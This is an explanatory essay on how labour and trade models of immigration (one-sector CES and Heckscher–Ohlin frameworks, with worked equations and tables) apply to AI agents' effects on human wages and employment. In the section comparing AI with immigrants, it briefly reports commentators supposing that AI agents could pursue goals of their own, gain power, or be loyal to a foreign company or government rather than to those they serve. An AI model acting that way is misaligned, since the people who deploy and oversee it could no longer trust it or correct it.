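# Complementary and Substitute Labour in Trade Theory as a Model for AI Agents, Wages and Employment

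## Complementary and substitute labour, and why AI is compared with migration

In labour economics, two kinds of worker are substitutes when an increase in the number of one lowers the pay of the other, and complements when it raises it. Economists have long used this distinction to study how immigration affects existing workers. Some now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work tasks with little human direction, because an employer can give them work that would otherwise go to a person. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) cites researchers who expect advanced systems to act as "drop-in remote workers". Tawil also reports a test on 220 professional tasks in which expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, as good as or better than that of human professionals 83 percent of the time.

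Employers produce goods and services by combining factors of production, which include capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour, often split into skilled and unskilled. In the textbook account, employers compete for workers, and the wage of each group settles at its marginal product, the value of what one more worker of that group adds to output. Employers lose money on the last person hired if they pay more than that, and lose staff to rivals if they pay much less. Pay therefore depends on a worker's skill and also on how much capital and other labour the employer has.

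A restaurant has four cooks and four waiters, and the fourth cook adds meals worth $200 a day. Several trained cooks then move to town and look for work. Economists call this a labour supply shock, a sudden rise in available labour that does not result from higher demand for it. The restaurant hires two of them. All six cooks share the same stoves and rely on the same waiters, so the sixth cook adds perhaps $160. The owner could let any of the six go and lose only about $160 a day, so none can hold out for much more than that. The waiters now have more dishes to serve, so an extra waiter is worth more than before, and restaurants bid up waiters' pay. The new cooks are substitutes for the old cooks and complements to the waiters.

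If the cooks had come because the town had become a resort, pay and the number of cooks might have risen together, and nobody could have determined the newcomers' effect from the payroll. If the owner later buys more stoves, the sixth cook's work becomes more valuable again, and some or all of the fall in cooks' pay is reversed.

### Three meanings of "complement"

The word "complement" has three meanings in this literature, and a statement can be true under one and false under another. The restaurant example illustrates the wage meaning, in which cooks complement waiters if having more cooks raises waiters' wages. From here on, "complement" and "substitute" refer to these effects on wages.

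Many economists use the words in a "gross" sense instead, based on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This measures how readily employers swap one input for another when relative prices change, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. Inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when σ is above 1. When one group of workers grows relative to the other, its share of the payroll falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Suppose the number of cooks doubles and the number of waiters stays the same. If σ is 0.5, a cook's pay relative to a waiter's falls to a quarter of its earlier level, and the cooks' combined earnings halve relative to the waiters'. If σ is 2, a cook's relative pay falls by only about 29 percent, and the cooks' combined earnings rise by about 41 percent relative to the waiters'. Each waiter earns more than before in both cases, as long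 as cooks and waiters are the only inputs and doubling both would double the meals. At a σ of 2, then, cooks and waiters are gross substitutes but also complements in the wage sense. Readers told that AI and human labour are "substitutes" need to know which sense is meant before concluding that anyone's pay will fall.

Trade economists also apply the terms "substitute" and "complement" to migration and trade. A country short of labour can admit workers, or it can import the goods those workers would have made abroad. Migration and trade are substitutes if admitting the workers reduces imports, and complements if it leads to more trade. This distinction concerns flows of people and goods, so it does not settle what happens to the pay of cooks or waiters.

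### From trade models to labour-market data

That last usage survives from early migration economics. Dustmann and Schönberg (2025), in *Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory*, a survey for the *Handbook of Labor Economics*, describe early work that grew directly out of trade theory. This work usually used a two-industry model, often called the Heckscher–Ohlin model, in which the industries use labour and capital in different proportions and both inputs move freely between them. In that model, an inflow of workers can leave wages unchanged because the country changes what it produces.

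Economists who extended the model, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, found that the effects of migration depended on whether the country trades the goods it makes, whether capital arrives with the workers, whether migrants send part of their earnings home, and whether the country is big enough to move world prices. Some also divided labour into skilled and unskilled, or treated migrants and natives as separate inputs. They had little evidence to test their conclusions against. According to Dustmann and Schönberg, when Michael Greenwood and John McDowell surveyed the field in 1986, most studies of natives' pay were simulations, in which researchers estimated how easily employers swapped one kind of labour for another and then calculated what effect an inflow should have.

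The shift came around 1990, when David Card studied the Mariel boatlift, the sudden arrival of Cuban migrants in Miami in 1980, and then compared American cities in a paper with Joseph Altonji. Both papers estimated the effect of immigration on natives' wages and employment directly from data on individuals. The new studies also relied on a simpler theory, the one-sector model, which Dustmann and Schönberg call the canonical model. In this model, the economy makes a single product from capital and several kinds of labour, and immigration is purely a labour supply shock. In its basic version, the mix of industries cannot change, firms cannot adopt a different technology, and migrants' spending does not affect jobs. Dustmann and Schönberg say that the existing literature has largely ignored this spending.

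The simplification made the data easier to work with, and research grew quickly. Leading economics journals published fewer than 25 papers a year mentioning migration in the early 1990s and about 150 a year in the 2020s. Surveys of the research still report little consensus. Dustmann and Schönberg argue that this is partly because different methods measure different things. A study that compares cooks with waiters after the new cooks arrive measures a partial effect, the change for the more exposed group relative to the less exposed one. It will show that cooks did worse than waiters, but not whether the waiters gained or both groups lost. A researcher would need the total effect, the full change in each group's pay or employment, to answer that. The same problem will arise in any study that compares workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

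The direct estimates come mostly from labour economists, whose basic model leaves out some of the things that may matter most with AI agents, such as where the income goes and which industries grow. The older trade papers routinely covered these questions.

### Who compares AI with foreign workers

The comparison is older than AI agents. In Marginal Revolution's *Will the proliferation of affordable AI decimate the middle class?* (2016), the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed thinking about AI as if it were additional natural intelligence, like that of newly educated workers in China. Tabarrok argued that such workers are imperfect substitutes for educated Americans, leaving plenty of room for complementarity. The one important difference was that Chinese workers keep a good part of their gains, while the gains from cheap and widely owned AI would go to consumers. This reassurance relied on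 Tabarrok's view that AI as a perfect substitute for human intelligence could easily be a hundred years away, which now looks far too long.

In January 2026, two well-known people used the phrase "AI immigrants" about two weeks apart to make opposite economic arguments. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, applied it to robots at the CES technology show in Las Vegas. Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'* (2026) reports that he put the world's shortage of workers in the "tens of millions" and said robots would create jobs, because "when the economy grows, we hire more people". Huang comes close to claiming that robots complement human workers, and his company sells the software robots run on. He also doesn't separate the effect of the labour shortage from the effect of the robots. Ageing populations make workers scarce, which would normally push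 up their pay. Robots that fill the vacancies may keep factories open but still hold wages below the level the shortage would have produced.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase at Davos on 22 January. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he describes millions of AIs that cross borders at the speed of light without visas. He says they bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but also the three problems that critics attribute to human immigrants: they take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. Harari doubted that these charges hold for all human immigrants but thought they would "definitely be true" of AI, whose loyalty would probably lie with a company or government in China or the United States. Most of the speech leads up to the question of whether countries should recognise AIs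 as legal persons. Harari spent only a sentence or two on jobs and did not explain how wages or hiring would adjust.

The comparison has become a slogan on the American right. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* reports on a 2026 debate in Dallas at which Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, used the term "algorithmic immigrant" five times. Allen said that AI companies were using data centres to train replacements for American workers, which is a claim about substitute labour. He also compared a data centre with a mosque that neighbours do not want, extending hostility towards Muslims to data centres. Gizmodo doubted that the term would catch on. *Here's How AI Could Help End Mass Migration* (Bolt, 2026) reports a contrasting argument from the conservative activist Christopher Rufo, that AI could be an answer to mass migration. His argument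 holds only if AI does the jobs migrants now do, which is an empirical question.

### The economic claim on its own

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has compared AI with immigration in two companion essays. In *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, Grace (2026) groups together the fears that cheap newcomers will undercut local wages, may not share local values, and may end up with power over everything. *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026) separates two developments behind these fears. One is a glut of cognitive labour, which becomes far more abundant and far cheaper. The other is an influx of new agents with goals of their own, whose values nobody understands well. Grace thinks the glut alone "seems actively great" and sees the danger in its combination with the new agents and with very unequal control of the labour.

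The economic concerns about AI are worth separating from the cultural and political ones, because either set could be justified without the other. An AI agent with no politics could lower the pay of accountants, and one that raised everybody's wages could answer to a foreign government. The theory of complements and substitutes can help explain the effect on accountants' pay, but it doesn't cover romance, religion or loyalty. Its one connection to those concerns is foreign ownership, since the income from AI agents may go abroad if their owners live there.

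Economists who model AI as labour, or as a competitor to it, deal only with the economic half of the comparison with migration. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, those who complement it, and those specific to the production of final goods. As AI improves, the pay of complementary workers rises throughout. The pay of replaceable workers falls, even though the AI industry employs some of them, because they lose more work elsewhere than they gain there. In one version of the model, their pay later stabilises as a share of national income and starts to grow again.

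Other economists treat AI as billions of added workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems apply for posts alongside people and employers can hire or dismiss either. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when the AI systems cost 70 percent of the human wage, but by 9.2 points when they cost the same as people, because only the cheaper AI led firms to expand. These simulated results depend heavily on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Still, they show that knowing AI is cheaper than human labour is not enough to predict how many jobs will be lost.

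Fortune (2026) reports that some economists instead liken AI to the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports to which the magazine attributes 59.3 percent of American manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019. In remarks excerpted by MIT, David Autor, who helped coin the phrase, said that American firms experienced Chinese competition as a "pure negative competitive shock", whereas AI appeals to firms because it can raise their productivity, though it may disrupt workers more. In this respect AI looks more like migration than like imports, because a cheaper worker, human or artificial, helps the employer and may hurt its staff, while a cheaper foreign product hurts both. This distinction is less clear when a new company built around AI undercuts an established one, a possibility that Tawil lists among the fears of those most alarmed about jobs.

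Migration economists have studied several channels through which an economy absorbs newcomers. Firms invest in more capital or change their technology, industries that use the newcomers heavily expand, existing workers move into tasks the newcomers do less well, and the newcomers spend their wages. Each channel protects existing workers only under certain conditions. It is therefore more useful to compare AI with immigration one channel at a time than in general, by checking whether the conditions that produced each migration result also hold for AI agents.

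AI agents differ from migrants in ways that may weaken the comparison. A migrant arrives with a particular set of skills, whereas an agent's skills can change with the next release. Migrants also spend their wages on things like food and rent, but an agent earns and spends nothing itself. It has an owner but no home country. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) stresses that agents can be copied, so a single successful agent can work in many jobs at once, rather than the one or two a migrant holds, and might come to dominate a market in a way no human worker could.

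If a condition fails, there is one less reason to expect wages to hold up, but that does not prove they will fall, because something else may support them. The same paper points out that agents could be cheap enough to do tiny tasks that nobody would have hired a person to do, in which case some of their work would displace no one.

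## How an inflow of workers changes wages when the economy makes one product

In the one-sector model, firms sell all they make at a fixed world price, and an inflow of workers can only change how much capital each worker has and which skills are plentiful. Dustmann and Schönberg's version covers both effects and, with one substitution, gives the condition under which more AI raises human wages.

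### The parts of the model

Firms make output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

A stands for the general productivity of the economy. The equation is the Cobb–Douglas function, in which capital always receives the same share of income, α. In the examples below α is one third, so the owners of machines and buildings receive a third of income and workers receive the rest. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling labour alone raises output by about 59 percent and leaves each worker with half as much capital.

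Labour is a mixture of low-skilled workers U and high-skilled workers S:

L = [θ·U^β + (1−θ)·S^β]^(1/β)

Here θ sets the weight of low-skilled work, and β determines the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, σ = 1/(1−β). This is called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ is the same whatever the mix of workers. At β = 1 the groups are perfect substitutes and L is a weighted headcount. In the basic model, immigrants and natives with the same skill are identical, so an immigrant cook competes with a native cook just as another native cook would.

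The price of renting capital, r, depends on the amount firms use, K: r = K^λ. If λ is zero, investors supply as much capital as firms want at the same price. If λ is infinitely large, the capital stock cannot grow. Newcomers work whatever the wage, but native workers supply η percent less work when their wage falls by 1 percent, because some stop working, move away or go back to education.

### The wage equation

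Each group's wage equals its marginal product, and wages adjust until firms want to hire everyone who wants to work. From these conditions Dustmann and Schönberg derive the percentage change in a skill group's wage. Slightly rearranged, their result is:

Change in the group's wage = −[ψ / (1 + ψη)] · M − [1 / (σ + η)] · (m − M)

where ψ = αλ / (1 − α + λ)

The group's own inflow, m, is the number of newcomers with the group's skill as a percentage of the natives with that skill. M is the average of these percentages across all groups, weighted by each group's share of total pay. It measures how much the economy's labour has grown.

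The term containing only M is a wage loss common to all workers. More people share the capital, so each has less to work with and adds less to output. ψ (psi) is the percentage by which the average wage falls when labour grows by 1 percent and natives keep working as before. This loss is equal for both skill groups because, in the model, capital is equally useful to both. This assumption rules out machines that replace low-skilled workers while helping high-skilled ones.

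The remaining part depends on m − M, the gap between the group's own inflow and the average. It lowers the pay of the group that receives more newcomers and raises the pay of the other. These changes are larger when σ is lower. They are zero if the two groups are perfect substitutes, or if the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives.

The natives' response, η, appears in both parts because wages fall less when some natives leave work. Suppose capital is fixed and the labour force grows by 10 percent, with no change in the skill mix. If natives go on working regardless of pay, wages fall by 3.3 percent. If η is 1, wages fall by only 2.5 percent, but natives work 2.5 percent less. A small fall in wages may therefore mean that many natives have stopped working, so Dustmann and Schönberg want researchers to study wages and employment together.

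In an example with two skill groups, low-skilled workers earn 40 percent of all pay, σ is 2, and natives do not change how much they work. The newcomers are all low-skilled and equal in number to 10 percent of the low-skilled natives, so the economy's labour grows by 4 percent. With capital fixed, the common term lowers all wages by 1.3 percent. The relative term lowers low-skilled wages by a further 3 percent, for a total loss of 4.3 percent, and raises high-skilled wages by 2 percent, for a net gain of 0.7 percent. If capital instead grows in step with labour, the common loss disappears, leaving low-skilled wages 3 percent lower and high-skilled wages 2 percent higher.

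The gap between the groups (the partial effect) is 5 points whether or not capital has adjusted. Borjas (2009), in *The Analytics of the Wage Effect of Immigration*, proves this in general for models of this type. Relative wages depend only on σ and the relative size of the inflows, while the average wage depends on other factors, above all the supply of capital.

High-skilled workers can also lose from an inflow that includes no high-skilled workers. With capital fixed, their wage changes by (1/σ − α) · M, which is positive only if σ is below 1/α, or 3 when α is one third. If σ is 5 in the same example, they gain 0.8 percent from the relative term but lose 1.3 percent from the common term, so their wage falls.

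### Whether capital follows the workers

When capital is fixed, ψ equals α, and each 1 percent increase in labour lowers wages by α percent. Dustmann and Schönberg call this the "worst-case" scenario. Borjas takes labour's share of American income as 0.7, which makes α 0.3 and the fall in wages 0.3 percent.

When investors supply capital freely at a constant price, ψ is zero and the average wage does not change. An inflow of workers makes each machine more productive, because more people are available to use it, so firms will pay more to rent it. Investors respond by adding machines until the return falls back to its old level. If immigration adds 10 percent to the workforce, capital also grows by 10 percent, which returns capital per worker and the average wage to their old levels. In an intermediate case, where λ is 1, a 10 percent inflow raises capital by 4 percent and lowers the average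 wage by 2 percent.

The usual worst-case figure, a 0.3 percent fall in wages for each 1 percent of added labour, assumes Cobb–Douglas production, which sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1. In Borjas's more general formula, the loss with fixed capital is capital's share of income divided by that elasticity, so a lower elasticity means a larger loss. Most of the estimates cited in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) lie between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.5, each 1 percent of added labour would lower wages by 0.6 percent.

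Economists know little about which case is closer to the truth. Dustmann and Schönberg cite studies in which firms invested more after an inflow of migrants, but they know of none that directly estimates how elastic the local supply of capital is. Researchers who simulate the effects of immigration therefore have to make an assumption. Borjas assumed fixed capital in a 2003 study, while Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri assumed that capital adjusts fully.

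Borjas later criticised such simulations, writing that their average long-run wage effects are "simply regurgitating the constraints imposed by factor demand theory". If an economist assumes constant returns to scale and a constant price of capital, the average effect is zero whatever the data contain. The criticism applies equally to models of AI that use these functions, since the choice of α, σ and the capital supply can determine whether wages rise or fall before anyone looks at evidence on AI.

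Borjas tested the common argument that demand for labour rises with supply because immigrants are also customers. He added an imported good to the model and let migrants buy both products. With capital fixed, the wage measured in domestic goods still fell by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of added labour. After capital has adjusted, wages recover fully only if the number of customers for the domestic product grows as fast as the number of workers. Borjas expected it to grow more slowly when migrants send much of their pay home. If customers grow by only 0.8 percent for each 1 percent of workers, and demand falls by 2 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, the wage measured against the price of imports stays 0.12 percent lower for each 1 percent of added labour.

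### AI in the same equation

Yango's model gives AI the place that a second group of workers has in the migration model:

Y = K^α · [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

H is human labour and K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The stock of AI is a, and φ is its productivity, so φa is the amount of work AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between human and AI work is again σ, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Yango treats AI as capital that firms rent, but in the formula it combines with human labour just as low-skilled workers combine with high-skilled ones.

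The effect on wages takes a few lines to derive. Let G = [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^(1/ρ) be the total amount of effective labour, human and artificial, so that Y = K^α · G^(1−α). The human wage is the extra output from one more unit of H. This equals the output that one more unit of G adds, multiplied by the amount of G that one more unit of H adds:

w = [(1−α) · K^α · G^(−α)] · [(G/H)^(1/σ)]

Collecting the terms in G gives:

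w = (1−α) · K^α · H^(−1/σ) · G^(1/σ − α)

If ordinary capital and human labour are fixed, AI can affect the wage only through G. More AI always raises G, so it raises the wage if the exponent 1/σ − α is positive, which means σ < 1/α. Yango sets α at 0.33, which gives a threshold of about 3.03. The same threshold determined whether high-skilled workers gained from low-skilled immigration.

The exponent combines two opposing effects. When AI increases effective labour by 1 percent, human work becomes scarcer relative to the total, which raises its value by 1/σ percent. But people and AI also share the same buildings and machines, which lowers the value of their work by α percent. The two effects cancel out when σ is 3 and α is one third.

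This explains why AI can raise wages even when AI and people are gross substitutes (σ above 1). Labour's share of income falls, but the wage rises if output grows by more than the share shrinks. In Yango's main calibration, σ is 2 and AI receives about 21 percent of the combined income of people and AI. With ordinary capital and human labour fixed, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.38 percent and reduces labour's share by 1.03 percent of its former size. The human wage rises by the difference, 0.35 percent.

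In the same calculation, the price of renting AI falls by 4.65 percent, which is 5 percentage points below the change in the human wage. This gap matches Borjas's rule for relative wages, which divides the 10 percent increase by a σ of 2. For migrants, the rule implies that the less alike immigrants and natives are, the more of the wage loss from a new inflow falls on immigrants who are already there. Similarly, an inflow of AI reduces what owners of existing systems earn from each one.

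*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) uses a related production function for a Latin American economy that imports AI, but places the boundary between substitution and complementarity at a σ of 1. In its model, cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers under substitution and increases it under complementarity. That boundary is correct for labour's share of income but not for the wage when capital is fixed, as the cases between 1 and 3 show. The simulations also include foreign debt and an informal sector, so the outcome for workers depends on more than σ.

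### How plausible is a σ below 3?

Yango regards a σ above 3 as empirically implausible because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour run from about 0.4 to 1.3. These estimates concern ordinary capital, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. A firm may buy an AI agent precisely because it does what an employee does, whereas a conveyor belt does something a worker cannot. Immigrants with the same skills as natives may be a closer comparison, and two studies that Dustmann and Schönberg tabulate put the elasticity between these two groups at about 7 and 19. If AI agents were equally close substitutes for human workers, more of them would lower wages for as long as capital stayed fixed.

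The threshold may also be lower than 3. Yango generalises the model so that the elasticity between ordinary capital and effective labour need not be 1, and the threshold becomes that elasticity divided by capital's share of income. With the estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for that elasticity, the threshold lies between roughly 1.2 and 2.1. Yango's own σ of 2 would then lower wages over most of that range. Wages are more likely to fall when AI replaces people easily but neither can replace buildings and equipment. This seems to fit an economy where agents can take over office work while factories, laboratories and power stations remain scarce.

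More AI is more likely to raise human wages if ordinary capital can grow. When investors supply capital at a constant price, it grows in proportion to effective labour, and the wage-lowering effect of α disappears. More AI then raises the human wage at any finite σ and leaves it unchanged if people and AI are perfect substitutes. In the intermediate case where λ is 1, the threshold for σ rises from 3 to 5. The condition σ < 1/α therefore applies to the period before capital has adjusted.

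That period may last longer with AI than with migrants. Migrants raise the return on machines without using up the savings that could pay for new ones, whereas building AI systems draws on those same savings. When Yango simulates a 1 percent improvement in AI productivity, investors move money into AI, and the stock of ordinary capital shrinks before recovering. With σ at 2, the wage still rises immediately, but by only 0.027 percent.

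### From small inflows to very large ones

Dustmann and Schönberg's equations are approximations for a small inflow. They take the slope of the wage at the starting point and extend it in a straight line. This works well for most migration, but a country could acquire AI agents in far greater numbers than it has ever admitted migrants.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, fixed capital and an α of one third, and firms start using AI agents that each do the work of one person. If agents and people are perfect substitutes, the wage is proportional to the total number of both raised to the power −1/3. Ten agents multiply the total by 1.1, so the wage falls to 96.9 percent of its old level. A thousand agents multiply it by 11, so the wage falls to 45 percent of its old level. The table compares these exact results with the straight-line formula, and adds one case with σ above 3 and one with σ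 below 3.

| AI agents per 100 workers | Straight-line formula, perfect substitutes | Exact change, perfect substitutes | Exact change, σ = 5 | Exact change, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.3% | −3.1% | −2.4% | +9.6% |
| 100 | −33% | −21% | −11% | +26% |
| 1,000 | −333% | −55% | −28% | +61% |

With ten agents, the straight-line formula is off by about 0.2 points. With a thousand, it predicts that wages will fall by more than three times their original level, which is impossible. If σ were exactly 3, the wage would not change in any row.

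The signs in the table are more reliable than the sizes, and the large gains at a σ of 2 warrant some caution. The calculation starts from an economy with no AI, and a CES function with a low σ makes the first units of a new input extremely valuable. In Yango's calibration, where firms already use AI, adding more has a much smaller effect.

The straight-line approximation can also miss gains to existing workers. In the earlier example with two skill groups, a σ of 2 and freely supplied capital, it gives no change in their average pay. That is nearly right when newcomers add 10 percent to the low-skilled workforce, since the exact gain is only 0.05 percent. If newcomers double that workforce, the approximation gives a 30 percent loss for low-skilled workers and a 20 percent gain for high-skilled workers. The exact figures are an 18 percent loss and a 17 percent gain, and existing workers'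 average pay rises by 2.9 percent.

A very large inflow also makes full capital adjustment a much stronger assumption. When agents are perfect substitutes for workers, adding ten agents per 100 workers requires 10 percent more capital to restore wages. Adding a thousand requires eleven times the original capital. Investors would have a strong incentive to build it, because the return on capital would at first be almost five times its old level, but factories and power stations take years to complete. If λ were 1, capital would grow to only 2.6 times its original size and wages would remain 38 percent lower.

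All these calculations hold α and σ constant and take the number of agents as given, although firms could add agents whenever they cost less than people. A constant σ is a reasonable simplification when researchers compare cities whose immigrant populations differ by a few percentage points. Such comparisons offer little guidance on whether employers could still substitute agents for people as easily if there were ten agents for every worker.

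## How an open economy absorbs an inflow by changing what it produces

In the one-sector model, employers have only one use for newcomers, so extra workers lower somebody's pay unless capital grows. A country that makes several products and sells them abroad can instead make more of the goods that need the newcomers' kind of work and export the surplus. In the simplest trade model, this can absorb the whole inflow without changing anyone's wage.

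### Wages in a two-good economy

Dustmann and Schönberg set out a version of the Heckscher–Ohlin model with two industries and two kinds of labour. Workers move freely between the industries, so each kind earns the same wage in both. Firms compete, and doubling all their inputs doubles their output. The country is a small open economy, meaning it trades at world prices it cannot influence.

Suppose that a unit of good A takes 2 hours of manual work and 1 hour of desk work and sells for $10. A unit of good B takes 1 manual hour and 2 desk hours and sells for $11. Competition drives profits to zero. If a good sold for more than its labour cost, new firms would enter and bid up wages, and if it sold for less, firms would stop making it. Writing m for the manual wage and d for the desk wage, this gives two conditions:

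2m + d = 10

m + 2d = 11

The only wages that satisfy both equations are $3 an hour for manual work and $4 an hour for desk work. The number of workers does not appear in either equation. As long as firms make both goods, world prices and the two recipes determine wages.

The number of workers determines how much of each good the country makes. With 120 hours of each kind of work available, full employment requires:

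2A + B = 120 (manual hours)

A + 2B = 120 (desk hours)

The country therefore makes 40 units of each good. Then 30 more desk hours arrive. Firms can use them only with additional manual hours, which have to come from industry A. Making 10 fewer units of A frees 20 manual hours and 10 desk hours. With the 30 new desk hours, that makes 20 manual and 40 desk hours, exactly enough for 20 more units of B. Output becomes 30 units of A and 60 of B, and wages are still $3 and $4.

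Trade economists call the lack of change in wages factor price insensitivity. The change in output is called the Rybczynski effect, after Tadeusz Rybczynski, who described it in 1955. This effect magnifies the inflow. A 25 percent rise in desk hours raises the output of B by 50 percent and lowers the output of A by 25 percent.

The new desk workers are therefore neither substitutes nor complements for anyone in the wage sense, even though they are identical to the existing desk workers. In a one-sector economy, the same inflow would lower desk pay relative to manual pay by an amount that depends on σ, but here σ makes no difference. The value of output rises from $840 to $960, and the newcomers earn all of the extra $120, so existing workers gain nothing.

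This holds only while firms make both goods. The range of labour mixes in which they do is called the cone of diversification, and in this example it runs from half a desk hour per manual hour to two. At 240 desk hours, industry A has closed and B employs every manual worker. Any further desk hours have no manual hours to go with them, so the desk wage falls to zero and the manual wage rises to $11. If firms could vary their recipes, the desk wage would fall gradually, as in the one-sector model, and the distinction between substitutes and complements would matter again.

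Wages do change when world prices change. If the price of B falls to $9.50, the zero-profit conditions give a desk wage of $3 and a manual wage of $3.50. The desk wage has fallen by 25 percent and the price of B by only 14 percent, so desk workers can afford less of both goods. Manual workers can afford more of both. This is the Stolper–Samuelson result, published in 1941.

| Situation | Desk hours | Units of A | Units of B | Manual wage | Desk wage |
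|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 40 | 40 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Thirty more desk hours | 150 | 30 | 60 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| More desk hours than B can use | 250 | 0 | 120 | $11.00 | $0 |
| Price of B falls to $9.50 | 120 | 40 | 40 | $3.50 | $3.00 |

The inflow also changes what the country trades. Suppose that before the inflow it consumed exactly what it made. If the newcomers spend their pay as residents do, the country now consumes about 46 units of each good, so migration has created trade, with 14 units of B exported and 16 of A imported. If the country had been importing B, it would now make some of that B at home, and trade would shrink. Robert Mundell's 1957 model describes this second case, in which migration and trade are substitutes. *The Employment and Wage Effects of Immigration* (Gaston and Nelson, 2001) uses the model to explain that industries competing with imports from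 low-wage countries often hire many immigrants because cheap labour at home slows their decline.

### When newcomers are a separate kind of labour

The result depends on having two goods, whose zero-profit conditions fix two wages. Some trade economists, including Wilfred Ethier in 1985, treated migrants and natives as distinct inputs, which adds a third wage. Two conditions cannot fix three wages, so wages again depend on the number of migrants.

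Suppose that each unit of B also needs an hour of work that only migrants do, at $1.50 an hour. Firms making B then have $9.50 per unit left to pay everyone else, so desk workers earn $3 an hour and manual workers $3.50. If more migrants arrive and their wage falls to 75 cents, firms have $10.25 left. The desk wage rises to $3.50 and the manual wage falls to $3.25. The migrants are therefore complements to desk workers and substitutes for manual workers, although they never do a manual worker's job. They lower the manual wage by making B, which uses more desk work than manual work, more profitable. If industry A employed them instead, manual workers would gain and desk workers would lose.

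### What happened to industries after migrants arrived

Economists can test one consequence of factor price insensitivity without measuring wages. If wages stay the same, firms have no reason to change the mix of labour they use, so all the growth in one group's employment should come from the growth of industries that use that group heavily. In the example, a third of desk hours were in industry A, which shrank by 25 percent, and two thirds were in B, which grew by 50 percent. The weighted average, which researchers call the between-industry part, is 25 percent and equals the increase in desk hours. Any remaining growth is the within-industry part, which arises when firms in an industry employ more of the group per unit of output or per worker.

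Hanson and Slaughter (1999), in *Labor-Market Adjustment in Open Economies*, broke down the employment changes of the 1980s in 14 large American states, using 40 industries and four levels of education. Less educated workers' share of employment fell in every state between 1980 and 1990, even though changes in what the states produced would, on their own, have increased demand for these workers. Most of the adjustment came from changes in production techniques, and in most states these changes matched those in the rest of the country. Hanson and Slaughter took this as a sign of national shifts in technology that favoured skilled workers.

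They then subtracted the national changes and the labour that non-traded industries had absorbed. The remaining changes in labour supply fitted the trade model much better. The output of traded goods changed in the same direction as the remaining labour supply in 53 of 56 cases, and in the median case these output changes accounted for all of the remaining change in labour supply. In *The Rybczynski Theorem, Factor-Price Equalization, and Immigration*, the same two economists also found that changes in states' output broadly matched changes in their labour supply. For example, California's clothing, textile and food industries grew rapidly after Mexican workers arrived.

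The calculation is an accounting identity, as Hanson and Slaughter acknowledge, so it cannot show that the new workers caused the new output. Some of those workers may have moved to a state because its industries were already growing. *Do Local Relative Factor Supplies Affect Local Relative Factor Prices?* reports a rerun of their model and argues, against their interpretation, that a state's relative labour supplies do affect its relative wages.

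To address the problem of cause, later researchers used where earlier migrants had settled to predict where new ones would go. Their results go against the theorem. In *The Diffusion of Mexican Immigrants During the 1990s*, Card and Lewis (2007) studied how American cities absorbed a growing supply of workers with little education. Most of the increase went into jobs within narrowly defined industries, which came to rely more on these workers. Card and Lewis found only small changes in the workers' relative wages, so a large drop in those wages can't explain the shift.

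Spain was a more demanding test. Its foreign-born share rose from 6 to 13 percent between 2001 and 2006, an inflow of more than three million people. Gonzalez and Ortega report in *How Do Very Open Economies Absorb Large Immigration Flows?* that in provinces with above-median inflows, immigration added 24 percent to the number of high-school dropouts but only 11 percent to the number of college graduates. In the published version, *How do very open economies adjust to large immigration flows?* (2011), they found no effect on the wages or employment rates of unskilled workers. The trade model predicts this result, but it also predicts that regional output will shift towards industries that rely on unskilled labour, which did not happen. Instead, firms within each industry employed more unskilled workers, mostly in shops, construction, hotels and restaurants, and domestic service. These industries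 sell mainly to local customers, so they could not have exported a surplus in the way the model requires.

Studies of whole industries may miss part of the Rybczynski effect. If a furniture maker that employs many unskilled workers expands while a more automated rival shrinks, the furniture industry appears to have changed its production methods, even though neither firm has. Christian Dustmann and Albrecht Glitz (2015) therefore examined individual German firms after an inflow of low-skilled workers in the 1990s. They found that shifts between broad industries absorbed very little of the inflow. Shifts in output mattered more between narrower industries, and more still between firms. The opening and closing of firms contributed about as much as shifts between firms. Most of the adjustment took place inside firms, which they attributed to changes in technology.

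Israel may be the closest case to a sudden supply of AI desk work, because it received a large inflow of relatively skilled immigrants from Russia. Gandal, Hanson and Slaughter found no sign that Israel absorbed them by changing its mix of output. Gaston and Nelson report that worldwide changes in technology had raised demand for skilled labour by more than enough to employ the newcomers. An economy that gains AI agents cannot count on a similar rise in demand, because the new technology would itself be the new supply of desk work.

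### The case for keeping the trade model

Gaston and Nelson wrote before most of these tests, but their defence of the trade model does not require the theorem to be exactly true. They argue that labour economists and trade economists share nearly all their assumptions, usually including competitive markets and fixed product prices, but differ over the number of goods. Labour economists assume one good, while trade economists assume at least two and often at least as many as there are factors of production. Gaston and Nelson find the trade economists' assumption a more plausible starting point because real economies make far more products than they have broad types of labour and capital. They call factor price insensitivity a "presumption", which evidence in a particular case can overturn.

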